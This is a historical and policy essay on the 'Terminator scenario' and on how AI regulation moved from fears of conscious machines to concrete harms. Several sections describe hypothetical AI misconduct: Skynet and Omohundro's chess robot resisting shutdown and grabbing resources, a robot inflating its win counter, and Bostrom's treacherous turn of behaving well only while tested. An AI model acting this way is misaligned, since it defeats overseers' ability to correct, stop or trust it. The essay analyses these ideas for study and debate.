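# Self-aware AI, the Terminator scenario and the turn to concrete harms in AI regulation

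## What people meant by self-aware AI and the Terminator scenario

A self-aware AI is a machine that knows of its own existence and has experiences, or a will, of its own. Nobody has shown that one exists. In the early 2010s, newspapers and some academics asked whether advanced AI might become self-aware and escape human control, and a few legal scholars proposed rules for the technology as a whole. The worry was nicknamed the Terminator scenario, and the name still affects how people remember it. By the end of the decade, most governments, and most of the lawyers who wrote about AI, had turned to software that discriminates, watches people or takes over their work.

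### The films

In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, released in October 1984, a cyborg assassin arrives from a future in which machines hunt the survivors of a nuclear war. Skynet, the computer network that ran American defence, started the war. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the same future, explains this to the woman the cyborg has come to kill. In his speech, quoted at length in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, he says the military trusted the network to run everything, and that it "got smart", judged all people to be a threat and chose extermination. Reese speaks of "a new order of intelligence" but does not mention self-awareness.

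In the Terminator films, the word "self-aware" comes from the 1991 sequel, whose timeline Kellman and Bahr (2026) retold for the Associated Press in *James Cameron tried to warn us*. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and humans no longer make decisions on strategic defence. It learns at "a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires on Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

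The story suited a time when computers were spreading and President Ronald Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a high-technology shield against Soviet missiles, as EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* points out. It was still the standard picture of dangerous AI thirty years later because of money and habit. Between 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and a Cambridge research centre brought together more than 150 experts to discuss how people portray AI. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, gives several reasons. Studios pay for films that resemble earlier successes, so the sequels kept coming. News outlets that depend on advertising want familiar, alarming pictures, and journalists in a hurry choose from a small stock. Stories also need conflict, which is missing from a world where machines behave well.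 In Britain the Terminator became the preferred image for articles on AI safety. This was not inevitable. The Royal Society's announcement of the review, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where the intelligent machine is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon.

Officials also invoked the Terminator. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for the problem of machines that can decide to kill being built before people have agreed on rules for them. His concern was with law and command, and it would have applied even to a weapon with no awareness at all.

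### Three claims under one name

The term "Terminator scenario" combines the claims that a machine is conscious, that it is more capable than people, and that people cannot control it. In reality, one of these can easily be true without the others, but in the films they all become true within minutes of each other and look like one event.

A pilot cannot control a heat-seeking missile after launch unless someone has built in a way to call it back, though the missile is not clever and nobody thinks it feels anything. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the same example to show that a machine can have a goal without consciousness. It says that a person chased by such a missile would hardly be comforted by the thought that machines have no real purposes. It also points out that someone hit by a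 driverless car is no better off if the car has no experiences.

Capability is just as distinct from the other two. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), a study of AI regulation, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman recounts how the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the board game Go and worked out new strategies that made it stronger than any human player. Its makers could still turn it off whenever they liked. A dog is conscious but poses no threat to human rule.

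Even in the film, self-awareness and the loss of human control are more separate than people remember. The generals hand the missiles to Skynet on August 4, and it becomes self-aware 25 days later.

Consciousness plays no part in current definitions of loss of control, the state in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, uses the term for cases where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the review, expert opinion on how likely this is varies greatly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control as well as those in which a system undermines it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose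 control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself. For example, if the software that balances a power grid failed badly, engineers would lose control of the grid even though the software had not gained it.

The word "self-aware" causes some of the confusion because it can mean having experiences or merely having information about oneself. A chatbot that correctly names its maker has information about itself. Researchers call this situational awareness, and it includes the ability to tell a test from real use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats it as observable behaviour that reveals nothing about inner experience. It is still a safety problem, because an unconscious system that could detect when people were checking it could behave well only then. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes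 the uncertainty about whether any AI is or could be conscious as "profound". People respond to fluent conversation as if a person were behind it, which helps explain why the idea of conscious machines keeps returning to the discussion.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that consciousness does matter, because AI that was provably not conscious would be safer. A system that believed it was conscious might conclude that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's, and that killing all humans was therefore morally right. A system with good grounds to think it was unconscious would have no such reason. This links the first claim to the third, but through the system's beliefs about itself. A machine with no experiences that mistakenly believed it had them would be just as dangerous.

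The idea that AI might have a will has caused more trouble than the idea that it might have experiences. In 2009 the security analyst P. W. Singer set out four conditions for a Skynet-style takeover in Brookings' *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, the first of which was a survival instinct or will to power. Ten years later the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that machines would not have such an instinct. They argued that animals want to survive because natural selection weeded out those that did not, whereas AI has been through nothing comparable, so its intelligence serves whatever goals people give it. They added that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate even among animals, since female Asian elephants are very clever and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

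Zador and LeCun's argument is good against Skynet, which fights to stay alive. It is weaker against the worry that the Future of Life Institute describes, which does not require a machine to have a survival instinct. A very capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal could harm people without hating them, as people who build a hydroelectric dam can flood an anthill without hating the ants. Zador and LeCun assume that AI will serve the goals people set, but people could set bad ones. The two sides disagree about whether people can specify goals well enough, which does not depend on the machine's inner life.

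### Kinds of AI

Narrow AI is software for a particular task, such as playing chess, reading X-rays or sorting job applications. General AI would be able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Chesterman makes the same distinction and adds that general AI also raises questions about consciousness, which is one way general AI and consciousness became linked in legal writing. Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, a term made familiar by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that title. All three terms describe what a system can do. During the debates of the 2010s, every working system was narrow. The international documents of 2026 instead use the term "general-purpose AI" for a single system that handles many kinds of task, without claiming that it matches people at all of them.

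Machine learning is a way to get a program's behaviour from data. A programmer who wants to block junk e-mail could write rules by hand, such as rejecting any message that contains certain words. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, and runs a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until its guesses match the marks. Deep learning does this with a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in many layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. In a network for photographs, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to whole faces without being programmed to.

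Two consequences matter for the law. The finished program contains no line that states its rule, so even its makers may struggle to say why it rejected a particular person. It also reproduces the patterns in its examples, including those that come from past prejudice. The word "learning" does not imply awareness, although the fictional Skynet becomes self-aware after a few weeks of learning.

Deep learning began to produce striking results around 2012. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that researchers had developed neural networks, and nearly every other AI technique then in use, decades earlier.

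### The legal vocabulary

Chesterman uses "regulation" to mean public control of a set of activities, whether through binding rules, standards, taxes, subsidies or official recognition of a profession. He contrasts this with a situation in which the state loses control of activities it would normally regulate because AI systems now carry them out. This kind of loss of control can happen without AI being conscious or more intelligent than humans.

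Some rules apply before harm happens and others after it. In March 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A rule that applied beforehand might require the company to keep a trained driver in the car during tests. Licensing, the strictest rule of this type, bars anyone from selling a product or carrying out an activity until an authority has approved it, as with new medicines.

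Liability rules determine who pays after an accident. Under negligence, the pedestrian's family would have to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. Under strict liability, which courts have long applied to people who use explosives or keep dangerous wild animals, they would have to prove only that the car caused it. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to put fewer cars on the road, because it pays even for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, which it would not under negligence. The difference matters more when nobody can fully explain the software, because a family may be unable to show who was careless.

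The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, describes the choice between acting early and acting late as one between the "precautionary principle", which limits or bans some applications in advance for fear of the worst case, and "permissionless innovation", which allows experiments and deals with problems as they come up. The choice depends largely on how bad the worst case is. People who take the end of civilisation seriously as a possibility tend to favour rules that apply in advance, because a company could not compensate anyone for it afterwards, the way it can compensate a bereaved family.

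Lawmakers must also decide what to regulate. They can regulate AI as a whole, through one statute or agency, or regulate its uses, with employment law covering hiring software and road-safety law covering cars. This choice is separate from the question of when to regulate. A legislature could require a licence for one use, such as medical diagnosis, or make the owners of every AI system strictly liable. Officials who regulate a particular use already know the field, but this approach is less suited to dangers that appear before a system has any particular use, for instance while its developer is still testing it.

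### The usual account

In the usual story about the 2010s, writers first worried about conscious machines and killer robots, and serious people turned to AI's real faults once deep learning had put it into offices, police departments and phones. The Economist's *There are no killer robots yet* gave a short version as 2019 began, saying that the term AI might bring to mind rampaging Terminators but the reality was dictated text messages and smart speakers. Because AI, like electricity, can be applied in almost any field, The Economist saw no need for a dedicated body modelled on America's Food and Drug Administration, and wanted governments to adapt the existing rules on privacy, discrimination and vehicle safety. Two years later, Chesterman called the chance that a general AI might put its own priorities above those of humans "non-trivial", but devoted his book to the "more immediate challenges"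 of narrow systems.

Chesterman's footnotes give some reason to doubt that the early literature was really about self-awareness. He lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the speculative works on "what might be termed robot consciousness", although Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance. If the best-known book on the subject was misclassified this way, other works may have been too.

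Deep learning may have caused the shift, since the dates roughly fit, but the complaints could have grown without it. A hiring program can discriminate with much simpler statistics, and the police had cameras and databases long before 2012.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a separate section on loss of control, so the older concern has at least returned. It may have replaced the concern with discrimination, surveillance and jobs, or the two may now exist together.

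## 2000 to 2013: the fear of uncontrollable machines enters legal writing

In April 2010 John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, asked in *Accelerating AI* what the United States government should do about machines that might outthink people and escape their control (McGinnis, 2010). Lawyers had almost ignored the subject. The one earlier legal article on AI that he singled out, from 1992, was about whether a program could act as a trustee. The fear he addressed was about fifty years old and came from mathematicians, engineers and newspapers.

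### From Good's machine to Joy's warning

The mathematician I. J. Good had made most of the argument by 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Nobody would need to work any more, and the outcome would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

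Later writers mostly quote Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), usually dating it to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

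The explosion argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least no harder. If each gain took more effort than the last, progress would level off. Good (1962) considered a ceiling on machine intelligence in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* but thought one unlikely. He guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978.

Good's argument did not depend on the machine being conscious. In the 1962 essay he answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He said that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that machines might turn out to feel things after all. The Future of Life Institute was still using the missile example more than fifty years later. Good also expected cheap robots to cause unemployment and medical progress to cause overpopulation, and he wanted the United Nations to control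 a single great machine, in case several came into conflict. In the next piece in the same volume, which was about automation, Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed generously because he thought being out of work was harder than most jobs.

In the 1990s the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "Singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people. Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* describes a runaway process "beyond any hope of control".

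Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, took the worry to a much larger public. He had also co-chaired the American president's advisory committee on information technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that people should give up some technologies altogether. He had repeated the warning at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN by July, when Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, wrote a reply.

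In a hotel bar in 1998, Joy heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle reply that this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and the conversation alarmed him. But his argument applies equally to robots that feel nothing, because it rests on self-replication. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so the harm from one accident or attack can grow, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials, secret information and large facilities, but Joy thought the new technologies would need little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.

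Joy expected computers to be about a million times more powerful by 2030. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that it was a small step from there to robots that build improved copies of themselves. He argued that fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and that defensive shields would be as dangerous as the threat, since a proposed artificial immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere. He saw only one realistic choice, relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

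Joy's argument about copying applies better to an engineered virus than to a robot. A virus needs only hosts, while a robot that builds robots needs metal, chips and factories, and Joy did not explain how a small group would get them. Software copies itself easily, but Joy thought runaway copying on a computer network would at worst take down the network.

Joy's article also describes people losing control gradually, without the machines seizing it. The scenario comes from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Kurzweil had reprinted. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run any other way and switching them off "would amount to suicide". The Singapore Consensus includes much the same possibility. In Kaczynski's other scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody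 else's labour. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Lost work and concentrated power were thus central to a famous article about runaway robots.

To verify relinquishment, Joy proposed a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He accepted that companies would lose some secrecy and everyone would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, so the model was weaker than he made it sound.

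### Friendly AI and the chess robot

Unlike Joy, who wanted nobody to build the dangerous machine, the Singularity Institute wanted it to be built safely. The institute was a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and said the institute aimed to reduce the risk that such an explosion would cause a catastrophe.

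Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI" for a machine that reliably acts on human values. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he argued that designers should build in the wish not to harm people from the start. They should also expect mistakes in their designs and changes in the machine as it learns, so it needs checks and balances, and goals that stay friendly as it changes. For the values themselves, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would collectively choose if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. A first AI would study human nature to work this out, then build the machine that people would want.

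Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal The New Atlantis, objected that nobody could ever guarantee that an AI would be friendly. A guarantee would require great powers of prediction and agreement on how to value the outcomes, and they did not expect better software or faster computers to produce that agreement. Even without a guarantee, a machine could still be much less dangerous than it might have been.

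Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the strongest reason to think that harmless goals were not enough. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described several "drives", tendencies that an advanced system will have unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), sets out the reasoning step by step.

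Omohundro uses "intelligent system" to mean one that tries to achieve a goal by choosing the actions most likely to achieve it. The system can have any goal and be built in any way. If it can improve its own software, it has a strong reason to do so, because the gain lasts for its whole future. But a careless change might alter its goal, and it would then behave badly for ever by its present standards. It therefore has reason to study itself closely and state its goals precisely before it changes anything.

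The precise form is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. To value an action, the system multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

It then picks the action with the highest total. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics that anyone who does not act as if following this rule can be exploited. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for each trip and end up back where they started.

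The drives then follow from the arithmetic. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will unplug it today. Its expected total is 900 games. If guarding the plug takes up the time for five games and removes the danger, the total rises to 995, so the robot guards the plug. A version of itself that preferred draughts would play less chess, so it also protects its utility function. More energy, matter and computing time mean more games, so it acquires those too, regardless of who owns them. Omohundro doubted that programmers could forbid any of this, because a capable system would treat the prohibition as a problem to solve.

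The chess robot would resist its owner because resistance scores 995 against 900, a calculation that includes no feelings or will to live. Skynet, by contrast, attacks because it becomes conscious. Omohundro's blog was called Self-Aware Systems, but his machines are self-aware only in the sense that they have information about themselves.

Omohundro's critics disputed the link between a program's goal and its behaviour in the world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves, so its goal has no meaning outside the game and no amount of computing power could lead it to resist being unplugged. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro gave his robot a model of the physical world and the ability to act there, and a system of that kind can represent being unplugged.

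His assumption about time is more vulnerable, because a robot that wanted to win only the current game would have little reason to guard its plug afterwards. The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because a machine that lets people switch it off is following the rule too, if its utility function values obeying them enough. So the drives depend on which goals people manage to build in, and Omohundro acknowledged this when he said designers could counteract them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that early audiences were hostile, with people standing up, red in the face, to dispute a point that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends.

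### The AAAI panel and the newspapers

AI researchers were less worried. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to study public anxieties about AI and to consider research guidelines and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. Its 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of altering DNA in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, but the AI panel had not halted any work, and its chairs noted that progress in AI had, if anything, been disappointingly slow.

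Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted the prospects of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. They suggested explaining to the public how unlikely these outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel's list of those challenges, much like what governments would study ten years later, included privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, and criminals or hostile governments using AI to study people and attack them covertly. A group on law and ethics discussed who should pay when an autonomous system did costly and unforeseen harm. It also discussed systems that might decide on medical treatment or choose targets for weapons, and worried about machines that appear to care about people but have no such feelings.

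The doubt was less uniform than the report suggests. David McAllester chaired the group that examined loss of control. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, he thought that computers might surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. The panel also recommended research on how to verify what complex systems will do, which would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

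Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the machine-ethics community had been at Asilomar. Their book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, published the same year, is about building moral decision-making into machines, a problem that arises with medical and military robots long before any machine could take over.

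By the time the interim report appeared in August, many people had already read about the meeting in the newspaper. That May, *The Coming Superbrain* (Markoff, 2009), John Markoff's article in The New York Times, had opened with the film *Terminator Salvation*, then in cinemas, and with Skynet gaining self-awareness. In July the paper ran his article on the panel, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), on its front page. The article began with a robot that could plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and Predator drones. The caption under a picture of the robot read, "Servant now, master later?"

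The blogger at Computational Complexity, who knew several of the panel members, thought the article read a bit like a bad science-fiction story. The conservative American opinion site Hot Air reproduced a passage about Good, Vinge and the Singularity under the headline *Slowly but surely, Skynet becoming self-aware* (2009), which added consciousness to an argument Good had made without it.

Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the much longer study of that name grew out of the panel. Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, remembered the mood in 2009 as careful study without urgency. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

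### McGinnis's case for speeding AI up

McGinnis began from Markoff's two articles. He thought they expressed a fear of machines that nobody could control and a fear of what computers would do to war, and he considered both "overblown". But he accepted that machines might well surpass people, which put him at odds with most of the AAAI panel, who found the alarming scenario unlikely.

McGinnis gave three conditions for strong AI, his term for general AI. The first is functionalism, the view that thinking can take place in any suitable system, electronic or biological. Searle objected with the example of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. McGinnis preferred the reply that the room as a whole, including the man and the instructions, understands Chinese. The dispute hardly matters to a lawyer concerned with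 safety, because answers good enough to design a weapon or empty a bank account would be dangerous whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese.

The second condition is enough computing power. McGinnis relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, and expected computers to be a million times more powerful in thirty years. That requires doubling every eighteen months, since doubling every two years gives an increase of only about 33,000 times. He expected hardware to match the human brain between 2025 and 2030, or by mid-century if progress slowed, so his conclusion would hold even if the million-fold estimate were much too high.

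Software was the weakest of the three parts of McGinnis's case in 2010. He pointed out that computers had been beating the best chess players since 1997 and that cars could drive themselves through city traffic, but he admitted that chess is a completely formal system. He had better evidence when he returned to the subject in 2017 in *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in Law & Liberty. By then AlphaGo had beaten the best Go player after learning from 30 million games, without its programmers writing in any strategy.

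McGinnis thought people assessing the danger of strong AI made a basic error by confusing human abilities with human nature. He argued that evolution made animals put themselves first but has not shaped AI, as Zador and LeCun would also argue nine years later. McGinnis was more careful than they were about the exceptions. He acknowledged that researchers might improve AI through tournaments in which versions defeat one another, which would resemble evolution, and he could not rule out that a will to power would emerge in some other way.

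The argument succeeds against the fear of malicious machines, but it does not address the chess robot, which never evolved and has no ill will toward anyone. McGinnis recognized this remaining risk and called it indifference. A machine might solve a problem in a way that harmed people because nobody had programmed it to take them into account. He thought indifference was "much more easily cured" than malevolence, since programmers can make a machine weigh human values in its decisions.

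The weakest step in McGinnis's essay is the claim that the right programming would easily solve the problem. Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible. Its best strategy is to stop playing and raise the number directly, although the programmer meant it to win games. Mistakes in specifying human values would be harder to notice, and a system that protects its utility function would resist correction. McGinnis himself conceded that the government could neither write clear requirements for friendly AI nor define the end state, which makes it hard to see how the solution could be easy.

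He then argued against Joy's proposal. If the United States alone gave up AI, hostile states would gain an advantage, so the agreement would have to be worldwide, and no one could verify it. Inspectors still struggle with Iran and North Korea, even though a nuclear bomb takes large installations and resources that few groups besides states have. AI can be developed in many ways, some of them undiscovered, and "research can be done in a garage". Many scientists would refuse to take an oath, governments would not let their scientists keep it, and industry would pay people to break it. Even willing scientists could not tell which discoveries would turn out to matter.

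This argument is convincing against an oath, but McGinnis called the oath Joy's principal idea, when Joy had also asked for a system of inspection and admitted how intrusive it would be. McGinnis's stronger reply to Joy was that people could build AI in garages, and later writers on regulation asked whether anyone can still build the most capable systems out of sight. The garage argument is also a problem for McGinnis. If a few people with modest means could build strong AI, some of them might do so carelessly, and a government programme elsewhere would not stop them. He answered that friendly AI with a head start in computing power could help to find defences. In 2017 he added that dangerous AI was more likely to come from less free countries, where researchers face less criticism.

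McGinnis also moved quickly from arguing that a ban would fail to arguing against regulation in general. Neither strict liability nor a rule on testing products before sale requires anyone to inspect garages. The AAAI panel had raised liability the year before, and Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who drew on McGinnis's essay, later made liability part of a detailed proposal.

McGinnis wanted the government to fund AI research rather than regulate it, awarding grants the way the National Institutes of Health do for medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised both to advance AI and to provide safeguards. He preferred grants to a prize, which needs a clearly defined goal. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He cited work by the Singularity Institute, which seemed to him to want the government to stay out.

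Peer review works well when nobody can define the goal in advance, because specialists can judge one project at a time. But it applies only to people who seek grants. McGinnis reported that the Pentagon's research agency was spending billions on machines that depended on ever more computing power, so a "modest and inexpensive" programme was unlikely to produce the head start his plan required. Reviewers from the same circle as the AAAI panel would probably have doubted the danger as well, although the panel's interest in verification suggests that they would have funded some of the right work.

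Much of the essay is about the benefits of AI. McGinnis thought that AI could warn governments about other risky technologies, as a "fire alarm", and could bring more facts into political argument. He was also optimistic about its use in war. American forces had gone from 10 Predator drones in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. He expected robots to make chemical and biological weapons less useful, to let armies use non-lethal force because no soldier's life was at stake, and to favour the United States, which he trusted to keep the peace. He did not consider that a government might go to war more readily if its own soldiers were safe.

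### Nannies, agencies and a centre in Cambridge

Others looked for an option between Joy's ban and McGinnis's grants. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wanted to build general AI, believed that nobody yet knew how to make it friendly. In 2012 he suggested that humanity might first build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers, to guard against other dangers and hold back further AI until people had solved the safety problem. But the nanny itself would have to be safe before anyone knew how to make such systems safe. It would also have to watch everybody, and Joy had acknowledged the loss of privacy as a drawback of his own proposal.

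James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, proposed a partnership of governments and companies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a meeting like the one biologists held in 1975. Omohundro suggested building AI in stages, with each generation helping to build the next once people had proved it safe. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned against relying on confinement, because even a program that only made predictions and answered in text might cause unintended harm. None of these proposals depended on the machine being conscious. Most had no institution that could carry them out, though McGinnis's grants had a working model in medicine.

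In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The centre studied the threat of extinction from present and future technology, and its agenda covered AI, biology and the climate. The university announced it that November under the title "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future", an echo of Good. Scientific American introduced one of the founders as the co-founder of an "apocalypse think tank", and the British edition of Wired called the people who worked there "real-world X-men and women". In 2016 the centre created an offshoot under Price to work only on AI. Within two years the offshoot was helping the Royal Society find out why British articles on AI safety so often carried a picture of the Terminator.

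## 2014 and 2015: public warnings and the researchers who disputed them

Two of the Cambridge centre's advisers, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, soon became the best-known people warning about AI. On May 1, 2014, The Independent printed *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which Hawking had written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp as a rogue artificial intelligence, was then in cinemas. The four scientists wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so would be a mistake, possibly the worst in history.

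The four discussed the dangers in the order they expected them to arrive. Armies were already considering weapons that could choose and destroy targets by themselves. Next, AI might bring the economy great wealth and dislocation. They then turned to Good's intelligence explosion and to machines that could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They did not mention consciousness. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profits was doing serious research on the problem.

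### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), published in Britain that July, gave the fullest version of the argument. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. He thought the question might matter a great deal morally, but his book was about what would cause such a machine to exist and what would happen next.

The argument starts with speed. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction:

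rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Human engineers supply most of the effort at first. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system becomes more capable. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was likely enough to take seriously, along with the resulting chance that one project would get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

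In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A brilliant machine might want nothing except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible. To suggest that it was also likely, Bostrom pointed out that a simple goal is easier to build in than human values. That is true of goals that programmers write by hand, but it is less clear for a system that learns from human examples, which could pick up some human values along with human skills.

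The third step comes from Omohundro's drives. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but file them because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged and gathers resources for a similar reason. Unlike an animal, software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, provided that something with the same goal carries on.

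Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might be able to shape the future, could easily have a goal that no human shares, and would probably try to acquire resources without limit. Because people are made of atoms and depend on many other things that it could use, he concluded that humanity could easily and quickly become extinct. His best-known example is an AI that runs a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips.

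Choosing a better goal is hard. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. It might understand that nobody meant this, but it would still pursue the goal in its code rather than the one its programmers intended. Bostrom also considered giving the machine a conscience. If its goal were to avoid feeling guilty, it could remove the part of itself that produces guilt. The danger of the paperclip machine does not depend on whether it has an inner life.

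Bostrom did not trust tests either. A clever enough machine with an unfriendly goal would behave well while people were watching, because good behaviour would get it released. It would change only when it was too strong to stop, which he called the "treacherous turn". By this argument, good test results are almost no evidence that a machine already cleverer than its testers is safe. They are better evidence about weaker systems, because a system that learns to deceive will probably be bad at it at first, which gives its makers a chance to notice.

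Most of the expert criticism was about speed. Brundage's favourable review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so it can't be improved in one place, and no single project could race ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress, which casts doubt on the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio suspected that machines might hit the same wall of complexity that people do, which would explain why whales, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, complained in *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) that Bostrom never defined intelligence. The 2012 paper does define it, but not as the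 measurable quantity that the fraction needs.

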